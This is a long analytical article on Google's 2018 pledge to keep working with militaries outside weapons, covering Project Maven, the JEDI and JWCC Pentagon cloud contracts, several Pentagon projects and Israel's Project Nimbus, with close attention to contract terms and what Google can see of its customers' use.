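# Google's 2018 promise to keep working with militaries outside weapons

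## What Google said in June 2018 and the first projects that followed

On 7 June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a set of rules for its work on artificial intelligence that included a ban on AI for weapons. In the same passage as the ban, Google said it would continue working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

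Google's AI Principles grew out of a dispute over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Google won a Maven contract in September 2017 and, according to The Intercept (2018), tried to hide it behind ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The news broke in March 2018. Google told its staff that the deal was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2019) described leaks showing that executives thought it could be worth $250 million a year. More than 4,600 employees petitioned Google to cancel the contract and at least 13 resigned, according to Reuters' *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). On 1 June Google said that it would let the contract expire in March 2019, and on 7 June it published the principles. Google replaced them in February 2025 with wording loose enough, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls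 Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), to allow AI in weapons.

Much of what Google sells to organisations is general-purpose, such as rented computing power, storage and ready-made AI models. The customer decides whether to use these services for a hospital's appointment system or an artillery unit's maintenance records. The five fields Google named are activities of the customer. Ever since, Google has faced the question in its military business of whether a promise about such fields can govern the sale of general-purpose services.

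### The wording

Google placed its three-sentence statement on military work directly below a list of applications it would not pursue. The second sentence introduces five fields with "These include", so they are only examples, and a contract for payroll software or weather forecasting would also be consistent with the statement. In the third sentence, Google promised to "actively look for more ways" to help these organisations, so it planned to expand this work as well as continue it. The statement names no country. It refers to "governments" in the plural and to "the military" without specifying whose, and although "veterans' healthcare" sounds American, the wording applies equally to the Pentagon and other countries' defence ministries.

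Some readers took Google's limit to be tighter than it was. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* described the permitted work as "noncombat applications", a phrase that isn't in Google's text. Google had excluded weapons, but a unit in combat uses much more than weapons.

Any real limit therefore had to come from the four bans above the statement. Google said that it would not design or deploy AI for:

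1. technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
2. weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury;
3. surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
4. purposes that conflict with widely accepted principles of human rights and international law.

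The weapons ban is narrower than it first looks. It applies to AI, so plain storage, networking and email fall outside it whoever the buyer is. Injury must also be the technology's main purpose ("principal"), and the technology's link to that injury must be close ("directly"). The word "implementation" broadens the ban, since it could cover a harmless tool that a customer uses to injure people, but Google could apply it that way only if it knew about that use.

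For uses that its bans did not clearly cover, Google listed four factors it would weigh: the technology's primary purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt it to harm; whether it was unique or generally available; how large its impact would be; and whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom. Google did not say how much each factor counted or in which direction. Presumably custom work on a unique system called for the most caution. If so, a standard cloud contract with a defence ministry raises little concern about uniqueness or Google's involvement. It raises more concern about scale, and still more about adaptability, which is the selling point of a general-purpose service. A conscientious reviewer could therefore approve or reject such a contract.

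Software that predicts when trucks will need spare parts is not a weapon, but it can also schedule ammunition deliveries to a gun battery. The weapons ban probably doesn't cover it because its principal purpose is supply, though the closer the deliveries are to the firing, the harder it is to deny that the software could "directly facilitate" injury. Intelligence analysis is harder to classify. If a system labels vehicles in aerial video, an analyst singles one out, and a commander orders a strike, someone at Google has to decide whether the labelling was direct help. A combat unit also uses a general cloud for everything from leave requests to mission planning. GeekWire raised that case in June 2018, reasoning that if the Pentagon insisted on a single supplier for a cloud that would also serve troops in battle, Google now appeared to be out of the running for JEDI, a planned contract worth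 up to $10 billion. Google dropped out that October, as *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) notes.

Even the fields Google named are hard to separate from weapons work. Google listed training without qualification, though air forces train pilots to drop bombs. It also listed cybersecurity without distinguishing between defending a network and breaking into one.

### What Google told its cloud customers

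Google Cloud, the division that sells computing to organisations, also addressed its customers that day. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, its chief executive, Greene (2018), repeated that Google would not support AI for "weaponized systems" and accepted that this meant forgoing certain government contracts. She listed cybersecurity, productivity tools, healthcare and "other forms of cloud initiatives" as continuing work. Unlike the list in the AI Principles, hers included productivity tools and left out training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Her last item could cover any cloud business, so under her list Google Cloud could have offered the Pentagon nearly any of its products except AI for weapons.

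AI was also hard to separate from Google's other products. NZ Herald reported that Greene's staff often pitched machine learning as already built into Google's cloud services, including Gmail. The paper suggested that executives who wanted Pentagon cloud contracts might play down AI and talk about storage and email.

Greene also wrote that Google could "not control all downstream uses of our technology". A Google official similarly told Reuters that the company reserved the right to block applications that broke its rules but could not track every use of its tools, some of which anyone could download free and run in private. This is hard to dispute for free software, but it is a weaker argument for a cloud contract, because Google knows the customer, negotiates terms and can decline to sign. Even then, Google may have little sight of what the customer runs on the rented machines, and it needs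 that knowledge to enforce a rule about uses. In Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), Irina Raicu, the university's director of internet ethics, raised the open question of what responsibility a developer keeps after releasing a product with both civilian and military uses.

### Early criticism and the test of Maven

Critics mostly welcomed the weapons ban but criticised the wording around it. Peter Asaro of The New School, who had organised an academics' letter against Project Maven, called the pledge on weapons "really strong" in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. But he thought the surveillance clause left too much leeway, since standards differ around the world and nobody had settled who sets the norm. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, found it unclear which weapons "principal purpose" was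 meant to cover. He also cited CNBC's observation that Google's promise to "work to limit" harmful applications was less explicit than its earlier guidelines. Google reportedly explained that it could not control all uses of its AI, the same reason Greene had given her customers.

The other complaint was about enforcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the rules promising enough to recommend similar ones to other companies. But EFF (2018) objected that Google had not committed to independent review, which left the public relying on internal, secret processes. In Portside's *Google Sets Limits on Its Use of AI but Allows Defense Work*, one Google employee said such rules would be hard to trust if only Google interpreted them, because business interests could skew the decisions. This criticism is stronger than the one about vague wording. General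 rules always leave some cases unclear, and the usual remedy is to have someone outside the company decide those cases and publish the reasons.

Project Maven was the obvious hard case for the principles, and Google was still working on it. Common Dreams' *Why Project Maven Is the Litmus Test For Google's New Principles* (2018), which set out Amnesty International's position, argued that if Maven contravened the principles, Google had no excuse for not cancelling it at once, and if Maven was consistent with them, the principles must have "fundamental loopholes".

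Google accepted neither conclusion. The official who spoke to Reuters said that Google would not have joined Maven had the principles existed, because the work came too close to weaponry even though it focused on non-offensive tasks. A spokesperson told Portside that Maven did not follow the spirit of the guidelines. Greene said that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" and would finish the job without seeking another. Finishing the contract is a respectable position for a supplier that wants customers to trust it, but Google's reading of its rules is less satisfactory, because it did not identify which words excluded Maven. If the text of the weapons ban did not exclude the project that had prompted it, future cases would depend on how the people applying the principles interpreted their spirit.

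The Pentagon never accepted Google's description. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, insisted in Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* that it was not a weapons project and never had been. Google and the Pentagon had worked on the software together for more than a year, yet they disagreed about whether it counted as weapons work.

In an email obtained by The Intercept in early 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, confirmed that Google would not renew the contract. He said another technology company would take over the work and use "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform" for some of it, meaning basic computing and none of Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier. Walker did not name the company or identify the workloads.

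This arrangement does not conflict with the text Google published in June 2018. The bans concern AI, and under the fourth factor, providing a general-purpose tool is the lightest form of involvement. But it meant that Google could judge Maven too close to weaponry to build and still rent out computers for part of it, because the type of service counted for more than the field of work.

### Walker's account in November 2019

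By late 2019, Google's leaders were more worried about seeming hostile to the Pentagon than about seeming close to it. US officials had criticised the company for leaving Maven while continuing to work in China. General Joseph Dunford, then the country's most senior officer, warned that such work would help the Chinese military, according to Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon*. At a conference in Washington that November, Walker called it "frustrating" to hear doubts about Google's commitment to national defence. He said the Maven decision concerned "a discrete contract" and was not a broader statement about Google's willingness to work with the Department of Defense, and that the company was "eager to do more".

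Walker's list of current work, reported in Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon*, extended well beyond the five named fields. Google was working with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's AI office, on cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation. It was also working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on making AI less brittle, detecting faked video and continuing to improve computer hardware. Google was seeking more security certifications too, including, according to Defense One, those needed to provide cloud services for classified data.

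Walker still ruled out weapons, but his reasons had shifted a little. He said the technology was young and called for care, and that Google recognised "the limits of our experience in that area". A company can gain experience, so his version sounded less permanent than the 2018 ban, which had no such condition.

### The five named fields in practice

Google's **cybersecurity** work is the best documented. In December 2019 the US Air Force awarded Google a $2 million experimental agreement to assess its computer systems and advise on secure networking, according to Welsh's *Air Force partners with Google to improve IT security*. Google took on a larger project in May 2020, when the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose it to build a system for detecting and responding to cyber threats. Google Cloud (2020) said the unit would run its applications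 on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and manage them all from one Google console, with network monitoring, access control and audit trails.

Traditional network security guards the perimeter and gives considerable trust to anyone inside it. Google's design treated internal and external networks alike as untrusted and decided access to each application based on the user's identity, the state of the device and the context. The contract was worth "seven figures", according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DoD inks 7-figure cybersecurity contract with Google* (2020). Mike Daniels, who ran Google Cloud's government sales, thought the deal might lead to more Pentagon work. After year-long trials of prototypes from Google and two other suppliers, the unit gave Google a production contract, which Google Cloud (2022) announced in February 2022.

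**Training** was the subject of a December 2020 agreement that matches the 2018 wording exactly. Google agreed with the Defense Innovation Unit and the Air Force to help modernise initial flight training. The Air Force was assembling cheap simulators from virtual reality headsets, joysticks, rudder pedals and video gaming chairs, and wanted thousands of student pilots to use them in classrooms, in their quarters or while travelling. Google Cloud (2020) said it would supply hosting for the simulators, a single store for training data, software to connect the parts, its Workspace office tools, and engineers to help set everything up. Google had designed none of these products for flying. The Air Force's simulators and curriculum provided the training, and they ran on much the same services that Google sold to everyone else.

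**Veterans' healthcare** took slightly longer. In January 2022 the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian department that runs 170 medical centres, signed a multi-year, $13 million contract for Apigee, a Google product that manages the connections through which one program requests data from another. Google Cloud (2022) said outside developers could use it to build applications for veterans to file benefits claims or see their medical records. Healthcare is thus only part of the contract, and Google supplies the software that connects the applications to the data, not the applications themselves. Walker had mentioned healthcare work for serving troops with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2019 but gave no detail.

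There is little evidence of projects in **military recruitment** or **search and rescue**. Walker said in November 2019 that Google was "priming the pump" for further work on simulation, training and recruiting, which sounds like preparation for contracts. In his email earlier that year, he had listed search and rescue among the areas that Google continued "to explore". He named no project, customer or sum of money in either remark. There may be unpublicised contracts, but Google issued press releases for a $13 million software deal and a rust-detection pilot, and a rescue project would have made better publicity than either.

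### Rust, aircraft and office software

The rust detector is the most instructive of the projects outside the five named fields, because it is technically similar to Maven. The US Navy spends billions of dollars a year on maintenance and repair, and much of the inspection is manual. In August 2020 a Google partner, Simple Technology Solutions, began training Google's image-recognition software to find corrosion on ships and facilities, using tens of thousands of images, many from inspection drones. Navy specialists helped label the images. The resulting tool, redOx, ranked the worst patches for a human to check and went from pilot to production in six months, according to NAVAIR (2021), the Navy's aviation command.

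Maven and redOx both used machine learning to find things in drone images so that people did not have to look at every frame. They differed in what they looked for, which the customer and its contractor chose. For redOx, Google supplied AutoML, which Google Cloud (2020) described as a service for building custom vision models. AutoML learns from whatever labelled pictures a user provides, so it can be trained to find vehicles as readily as rust. Google's rules clearly and rightly permitted redOx, but they did so because of features of the project rather than features of the software.

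In July 2021, the Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office, which looks for technology to keep the fleet in service, agreed with Google to build a common system for aircraft maintenance. Suppliers could plug in tools such as software that predicts when parts will fail. One stated aim was to "optimize maintenance readiness". As in the earlier logistics example, the contract involves no weapon, but an air force with more aircraft fit to fly can fight more. That November, Google announced that the Air Force Research Laboratory was trying out Workspace, an example of the "productivity tools" on Greene's list, with some of its scientists and engineers.

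None of these projects broke the 2018 statement, because the five fields it named were only examples. A stricter statement, confined to those fields, probably would not have changed much of what Google built, since Google was selling the same two products inside and outside them. Google Cloud (2021) named Apigee and Anthos, its system for managing applications, as the basis of the aircraft maintenance work. Apigee was also part of the pilot-training agreement and was the only product in the veterans' contract, while Anthos was the foundation of the Defense Innovation Unit's security system.

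## The Pentagon cloud contracts Google refused in 2018 and sought in 2021

Most of the military projects Google took on between 2019 and 2021 had a stated purpose, such as finding rust or training pilots, but the Pentagon's main cloud contracts did not. JEDI was meant to put the department's data on one company's cloud for up to ten years, and that company would have served every kind of military user. Google withdrew from the competition on 8 October 2018, four months after publishing the AI Principles. In November 2021, with the same principles in force, it sought a place on JEDI's replacement, JWCC.

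### Two accounts of the refusal

In 2018 a Google spokesman gave two reasons for dropping out of the bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract (Hellard, *Google drops out of $10bn Pentagon cloud project*). Google "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the contract required government security certifications that Google did not yet hold. The spokesman added that Google would have offered to do portions of JEDI if it had been open to several suppliers. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, found it unclear why Google had waited until four days before the deadline to drop out. She also noted that some people asked why the principles ruled out JEDI but not Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China.

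Thomas Kurian, who succeeded Greene as head of Google Cloud, gave the reasons in the opposite order. Nextgov's *Google wants a place on the next big DOD cloud contract* quoted his blog post of 11 November 2021, in which he first wrote that Google "was not in a position to bid" for JEDI because of its classification levels and other technical requirements. He then wrote that because JEDI would have had a single supplier, it would have involved "certain projects" that were "incompatible with Google's AI Principles".

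Both accounts can be true, because Google could not have delivered all of JEDI without clearance for secret data, whatever it thought of the ethics. If the missing certifications settled the matter, its principles lost it nothing in 2018, but if the principles did, Google gave up a chance at $10 billion because it was unsure the work would comply with them. Each time, the reason Google put first suited its audience. In 2018 it had just been through a staff revolt over Project Maven, and in 2021 it was seeking Pentagon work. No public document shows which reason mattered more inside the company.

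In 2018 Google wanted assurance that the whole contract would fit its principles, but by 2021 it only needed to be able to avoid the parts that didn't.

### The argument for JWCC

The Pentagon had awarded JEDI to Microsoft, and Amazon challenged the award in court. In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract, explaining that technology had moved on during the delays, and announced JWCC, which would have several suppliers. At first it named only Microsoft and Amazon as likely to be capable of the work. Kurian's post was therefore partly a request for an invitation, and he promised that Google would "absolutely bid" if it got one. His ethical case went roughly as follows:

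1. A place on JWCC is mainly a right to compete. Pentagon offices make the actual purchases through separate task orders.
2. With several suppliers on the contract, another company can take an order that Google does not want.
3. Google can compare each order with its AI Principles before deciding whether to bid.
4. It can therefore accept the orders that fit and skip those that conflict.

JEDI failed at the second step because its single supplier would have had to do all the work. The argument fits what Google's spokesman said in 2018 about bidding for portions of the work, so Google did not invent it to excuse changing its mind.

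GovCon Wire, a trade publication, quoted Kurian giving mild examples of what the Pentagon might do with JWCC: storing personnel records, analyzing recruitment and keeping medical records. Google had also named recruitment and healthcare work in 2018. His last example, "advanced cloud solutions beyond storage or basic analytics", could describe almost anything, including processing drone video. *Pentagon asks AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle to bid* quotes him as writing that the principles would guide "what AI products we will offer" and which custom AI projects Google would take on. By that description, an order for plain computing power would not have to meet the principles.

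Kurian and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the plan at a staff meeting on the day the post appeared. Employees had voted on questions beforehand, and one about JWCC received almost 1,000 votes, according to NBC DFW's *Google's Pursuit of Military Cloud Deal Was Among Top Issues*, a CNBC report based on a recording. Pichai read the question aloud. It referred to Google's decision to stay out of JEDI because of its principles, then continued, "What changed? What is the bid about and why is it ok?"

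Kurian, who seemed to be reading from a script, replied that Google could help in many areas "with no conflict to Google's AI principles". He described JWCC as a purchasing framework for 28 agencies and mentioned Google's existing government work on weather prediction, cancer detection and aircraft maintenance. "No single vendor has to do all the work," he said. Pichai added that Google was committed to working with the government in line with its principles. Kurian accepted that some staff would still disagree.

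The number of suppliers was a real answer to "What changed?". But in their reported answers, the executives gave only examples of acceptable work and named no kind of order that Google would turn down. Kurian also did not address a New York Times report that his division had declared the bid a "Code Yellow", an internal priority that let it pull engineers onto the project. Employee opposition may have faded after that. Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract* described Google's staff in late 2022 as less resistant to military uses of its AI, and reported growing calls from employees to work on JWCC.

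### The contract and its terms

On 7 December 2022 the Pentagon awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies share a ceiling of $9 billion, and each is guaranteed only $100,000, Axelrod reported in *Alphabet, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon to Build Pentagon Cloud*. The contract runs for three years, with two optional years for placing orders, and the Pentagon expects the work to finish by 8 June 2028.

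Kurian wrote in November 2021 that security requirements were no longer a hurdle, but Google received approval for Impact Level 5 only about thirteen months later, in the week of the JWCC award. The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Under JWCC, levels 2, 4 and 5 cover unclassified data, and level 6 covers secret data.

The stated scope is much broader than Kurian's examples. According to the award notice published by the security news site HSToday, JWCC covers all classification levels "from the strategic level to the tactical edge". The tactical edge means equipment that troops use in the field, often with a poor connection or none. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* lists "greater lethality" among the benefits of a department-wide cloud and opens JWCC to all current and future "business and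 mission operations". In *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*, Copp and O'Brien (2022) expected JWCC to become a backbone for war operations that would rely on drones and satellites and need to get intelligence from them to troops quickly.

Google therefore could not rely on the contract's scope to keep its cloud away from combat, though this does not make the cloud a weapon. The limits had to come either from which orders Google chose or from rules on how the Pentagon could use what it bought.

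The Pentagon has published Amazon's copy of the contract, Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022). Google's contract came from the same solicitation and presumably has much the same terms, though Google may have negotiated exceptions. Google's copy does not appear to be public.

To restrict uses after a sale, a supplier needs a rule that binds the customer, a way to notice breaches and the power to act on them. Amazon's contract leaves little of any of these:

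- **Rules.** The government refuses to promise that it will not use services "in any manner which could cause serious bodily injury", calling such language vague and overbroad. Terms on a supplier's website do not bind it either. An acceptable use policy, the supplier's standard list of forbidden uses, would count only if the contract included it and it did not conflict with the government's needs.
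- **Detection.** A supplier may not audit the government's use of software licences, though it may ask the government to audit itself. When it measures how much the Pentagon uses, it may not monitor or collect the content.
- **Enforcement.** A supplier may not slow or switch off a service because it believes the customer has broken the terms. It must take the complaint through the government's disputes process and keep working in the meantime.

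The language on bodily injury is especially awkward for Google because it closely resembles the weapons ban. Google could promise not to build AI for injuring people, but under these terms it could not get the Pentagon to promise not to use Google's services that way. The government agrees to obey US federal law and follow accepted licence terms, so a narrower restriction was possible, but there is no public sign that Google asked for one.

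The Pentagon has ordinary reasons for these terms. A military that runs its logistics on rented computers cannot let the supplier turn them off during a contract dispute. But the terms mean that Google must apply its principles almost entirely before the sale.

Google's freedom at that stage is also less certain than Kurian implied. Under Amazon's contract, a supplier must be ready to compete for orders within 15 days of the award and is "required to accept" task orders after 30 days. The quoted phrase may only set a start date, and suppliers do not have to enter a competition. But Pentagon offices can sometimes choose a supplier without one, and the clause then gives that company no obvious way to refuse on principle.

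### Google's task orders

Google's orders have been small compared with the $9 billion ceiling. Federal Compass' commercial database entry, *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC)*, lists 12 orders between March 2023 and January 2026, with $8.8 million committed. HigherGov's database entry for the same contract, *HC105023D0002*, put the orders' current value at $42.3 million in December 2025 and their potential value at $84.1 million. The two databases clearly count differently, and neither total can be treated as exact.

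The best-documented orders are for general cloud services:

| Date | Customer | Purchase | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Navy | "Enterprise Cloud Offerings" | up to $6.8 million |
| September 2025 | Army | Google Cloud for unclassified and secret data | $46.8 million or $3.7 million |
| January 2026 | Air Force | Unclassified and classified Google Cloud services | up to $7.6 million |

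The award notice, as copied in GovContractFinder's *JWCC Google Cloud Platform IL 2-6 ECMA* (2025), gives the higher of the two values for the Army order, and HigherGov gives the lower. The notice also refers to a "JEFO", the document an office uses to justify giving an order to a supplier without the usual competition, so the Army had apparently decided it wanted Google's cloud in particular.

The Air Force order is the hardest to reconcile with Kurian's argument. It covers services for Cloud One, the office that provides cloud computing across the Air Force, and for its "current and future customers", according to G2Xchange, a contracting database. Some of those customers had not signed up when Google accepted the order. A reviewer could check that the order was for ordinary cloud services but could not compare these later customers' projects with the principles, because no one had chosen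 the projects yet.

The Navy's purchases work similarly. In December 2025 it announced a Google order, possibly the one from August, that would give its users access to generative AI and other services, up to the secret level and on disconnected equipment in the field. *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025) quotes a Navy official who called the use of several clouds essential to increasing "technical and warfighting capabilities". By June 2026 the Navy had placed a central order with each of the four suppliers, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. Google agrees to its central order once, and Navy and Marine Corps users can then pick whichever supplier's cloud suits their mission.

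The task-order argument therefore works well for an order such as a custom system for choosing targets, because Google could read the description and decline to bid. It works badly for an order that supplies a general cloud to a whole military service, which is a smaller version of what troubled Google about JEDI. Having several suppliers still helps a little, since a targeting team can use Amazon's cloud instead of Google's, but the team makes that choice. When the Pentagon awarded JWCC, Forrester similarly warned that Google "won't have full control" over where its technology is located or what it is used for.

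Google is not publicly known to have declined a JWCC order because of its principles, though it may have done so without any public record. Public records list the orders a company wins and sometimes the number of bids, but not which companies chose not to bid or why. They also don't show which programmes run on Google's cloud once an office has bought it. Amazon and Microsoft were ahead of Google in classified computing, so its small share isn't evidence of restraint either.

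The argument was also tested only briefly under the rules it was written for. Google dropped the weapons ban in February 2025. Federal Compass lists just five Google orders before that year, totaling about $2.8 million in commitments, and doesn't say what they were for. The Army, Navy and Air Force orders in the table all came later, when Google no longer had a published ban on weapons work to check them against.

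### JWCC and its successor in late 2026

JWCC as a whole has grown slowly. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had committed about $1 billion through it as of September 2026. Amazon had 55% of that and Microsoft 28%, while Google and Oracle shared the other 17%, or roughly $170 million. Much of the work is sensitive. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon official, most of it was at Impact Levels 5 and 6. The last optional year for placing orders would run from 8 December 2026 to 7 December 2027.

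The Pentagon is choosing suppliers for a successor, JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core, with a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to ten years. It asked large US cloud companies for bids by 6 October 2026. Edwards (2026) reported in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* that the new contract will again cover work from unclassified to top secret and extend to troops with little or no network connection, and that its objectives include AI and advanced data analytics. Google is eligible as a large US cloud company, but there is no public confirmation that it bid, and no award has been reported.

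## Project Nimbus and the Israeli military

Kurian's argument for JWCC depended on Google being free to turn down individual orders. Seven months earlier, Google had won a contract in Israel that did not give it that freedom. *Israel picks Amazon, Google for flagship cloud project*, published by Ynetnews, reports that the Israeli Finance Ministry chose the two companies over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM in April 2021 for Project Nimbus, a programme to move the state's computing onto commercial clouds. NDTV reported that Google and Amazon were to build data centres in Israel, with an initial investment of 4 billion shekels, and keep the government's information inside the country.

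Press reports usually put the contract's value at $1.2 billion, shared between the two suppliers. Its initial term is seven years, and Israel can extend it to as many as 23. Its customers include the central bank, the airports authority and the Settlement Division, a quasi-governmental body that expands Israeli settlements in the West Bank. They can buy services ranging from video calls to machine learning.

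The Israeli military was part of Project Nimbus from the start. Israel's Government Procurement Administration says in *Nimbus Tender* that it leads the project "in collaboration with" several other bodies, including the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). When Bloomberg asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Nimbus, he called it a request for proposals from the Ministry of Finance, according to KQED's *Protesting Project Nimbus*. The ministry did run the tender, but Pichai's description left out the military's involvement.

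### Google's defence

Google has answered questions about Nimbus with nearly the same statement for years. A spokesperson gave a full version in The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024). She said the contract is for work that Israeli ministries run on Google's commercial cloud, and that the ministries agree to comply with Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy. She said Nimbus is not "directed at" workloads that are "highly sensitive, classified, or military" and have to do with weapons or intelligence services, and that Google would not design or deploy AI as weapons or for mass surveillance.

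In 2018 Google named fields in which it would work with militaries, such as training and veterans' healthcare. It defends Nimbus differently, by saying that the contract is not aimed at a certain kind of workload (a computing job that a customer runs). Outsiders can often tell whether a project concerns healthcare, but only the customer, and perhaps the supplier, can tell what a workload is for.

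The phrase "directed at" also refers to purpose. A general-purpose service isn't directed at any particular task, so the sentence could be true even if an intelligence unit used Google's cloud every day. The phrase "principal purpose" gave the weapons ban the same weakness.

Google's description of the excluded work has also changed. In April 2024 it told TIME that its Nimbus work was not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. That wording would not exclude a routine, unclassified job for a missile unit. Weeks later Google moved the "or" to just before "military", making military workloads a separate category, which probably would exclude the same job. Google has not explained the change, and it may be accidental.

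The April statement also gave examples of the ministries involved: finance, healthcare, transportation and education. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* describes internal documents in which Google expected $525 million from the Ministry of Defense between 2021 and 2028, and $208 million from the rest of central government. That $525 million was about two-fifths of the $1.26 billion that Google expected in total, which included local government and healthcare providers. A defence ministry could spend that much on storage and office software, so the forecast does not disprove the "not directed at" sentence. But the list of civilian ministries was misleading, because it omitted the customer that Google expected to be its largest.

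Whether the defence is sound depends on what the contract allows, what Google can see of its customers' work, and what the Israeli military has done with Google's services. The evidence is much stronger on the first two points than on the third.

### What the contract allows

The Israeli government published a 63-page overview of the contract on its procurement website. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* reported in December 2024 that, under the contract's terms, the government "may make any use of any service included in the supplier's catalog". A separate document on the digital marketplace, where Israeli agencies can buy other companies' software on the two clouds, rules out any restrictions there, including "permitted use" rules.

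The overview also undercuts Google's point about its terms of service. Google Cloud's standard terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious harm, but Israel adjusted the suppliers' agreements, and only the adjusted terms apply to Nimbus. Nobody outside the deal knows how the two differ, and the Finance Ministry told The Intercept that the adjusted terms are confidential. Google's spokesperson, Atle Erlingsson, replied that Google had been "very clear" about the terms that govern Nimbus and that nothing had changed, but he declined to discuss the adjusted version. A few weeks earlier, Walker had told Google's staff that everything on its public cloud was subject to its acceptable use policy and terms of service.

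Walker was partly right, because Israel did agree to follow the acceptable use policy. But that policy was poorly suited to restraining an army. According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal*, an internal Google report rated the risk of a breach as relatively low because the Israeli government "should not be posting harmful content itself". That rating evidently concerned illegal images and computer viruses, not air strikes. The report also warned that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the way most favourable to the customer.

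The strongest evidence on enforcement came in October 2025, when +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian described leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republication of +972's article, reports that the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. A company that imposed restrictions would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. A ministry analysis listed only three limits on the government: it may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

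These terms restrict suppliers more than the Pentagon's do. Amazon's JWCC contract stops a supplier from switching off a service during a dispute, but it leaves suppliers some choice about which orders to compete for. Nimbus suppliers are not allowed to deny their services to particular government bodies, so Google could not use that choice to refuse to serve an intelligence agency.

This conflicts with a New York Times report that Israel had accepted Google's right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. The later report deserves more weight because it drew on the finalised contract, while the Times report drew on documents prepared for Google's executives. In 2021, reporters also asked an Israeli Finance Ministry lawyer whether a supplier could end its service, and the lawyer said that under the tender "the answer is no". Google could settle the matter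 by publishing the clause. It declined to comment on which Israeli demands it had accepted, according to The Wire, and repeated that nothing had changed. The Finance Ministry said the agreements were confidential and that both companies were "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

According to the same documents, if a foreign court orders a supplier to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the supplier must send the Israeli government a payment based on the telephone code of the court's country. An American order would mean 1,000 shekels (code +1), and an Italian one 3,900 (code +39). If identifying the country would reveal too much, the supplier pays 100,000 shekels. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and the ministry called the suggestion that Israel makes companies break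 the law "baseless". Nobody has shown that either supplier ever sent such a payment.

State-owned arms makers are also Nimbus customers. Rafael, which makes Spike missiles, and Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Heron drones that often carry them, must use Nimbus for any cloud services covered by the tender unless government committees grant an exemption. The rule does not require them to buy anything or to choose Google over Amazon. Rafael said in 2023 that it had begun moving some unclassified work to Amazon. The Intercept later reported that Israel Aerospace Industries buys from Google through Nimbus, but what it buys is not public. Google repeated its standard statement when asked how this fitted with its claim about weapons, and neither arms maker replied.

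A missile company's presence on the list does not prove that Google's cloud helps design missiles, since the company could be using it for payroll and email. But the contract gives Google no evident right to limit the company to those uses.

### What Google can see

In January 2021, about three months before Google won the Nimbus contract, its staff assessed the deal for executives. They predicted that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how customers used its software and could not restrict what information the Ministry of Defense or the Israeli Security Agency moved to the cloud. They warned that customers might use the services to facilitate human rights violations, including in the West Bank, and recommended that Google "secure additional assurances" if it went ahead. They also noted that Kurian would personally approve the deal, fully aware of the risks.

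Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google had hired to examine the human rights risks, made more specific proposals:

- Google should withhold AI and machine learning from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers.
- It should make its AI Principles part of the deal, so that Israel would be bound not to use the services for weapons, surveillance or harming people.
- It should carry out checks to make sure that customers were using the services as intended.

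Google can enforce limits on selling AI tools to armies without knowing how the armies use them, because it knows what it has sold. The New York Times reported that Google had imposed such limits in other countries. Google did not do so in Israel, and Israel did not add the AI Principles to the Nimbus contract. The principles therefore remained Google's promise to the public and placed no matching obligation on Israel.

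When The Intercept published the assessment in May 2025, Google declined to answer detailed questions about its view of Israel's activities or its control over them. Its spokesperson instead sent the statement Erlingsson had given the previous year.

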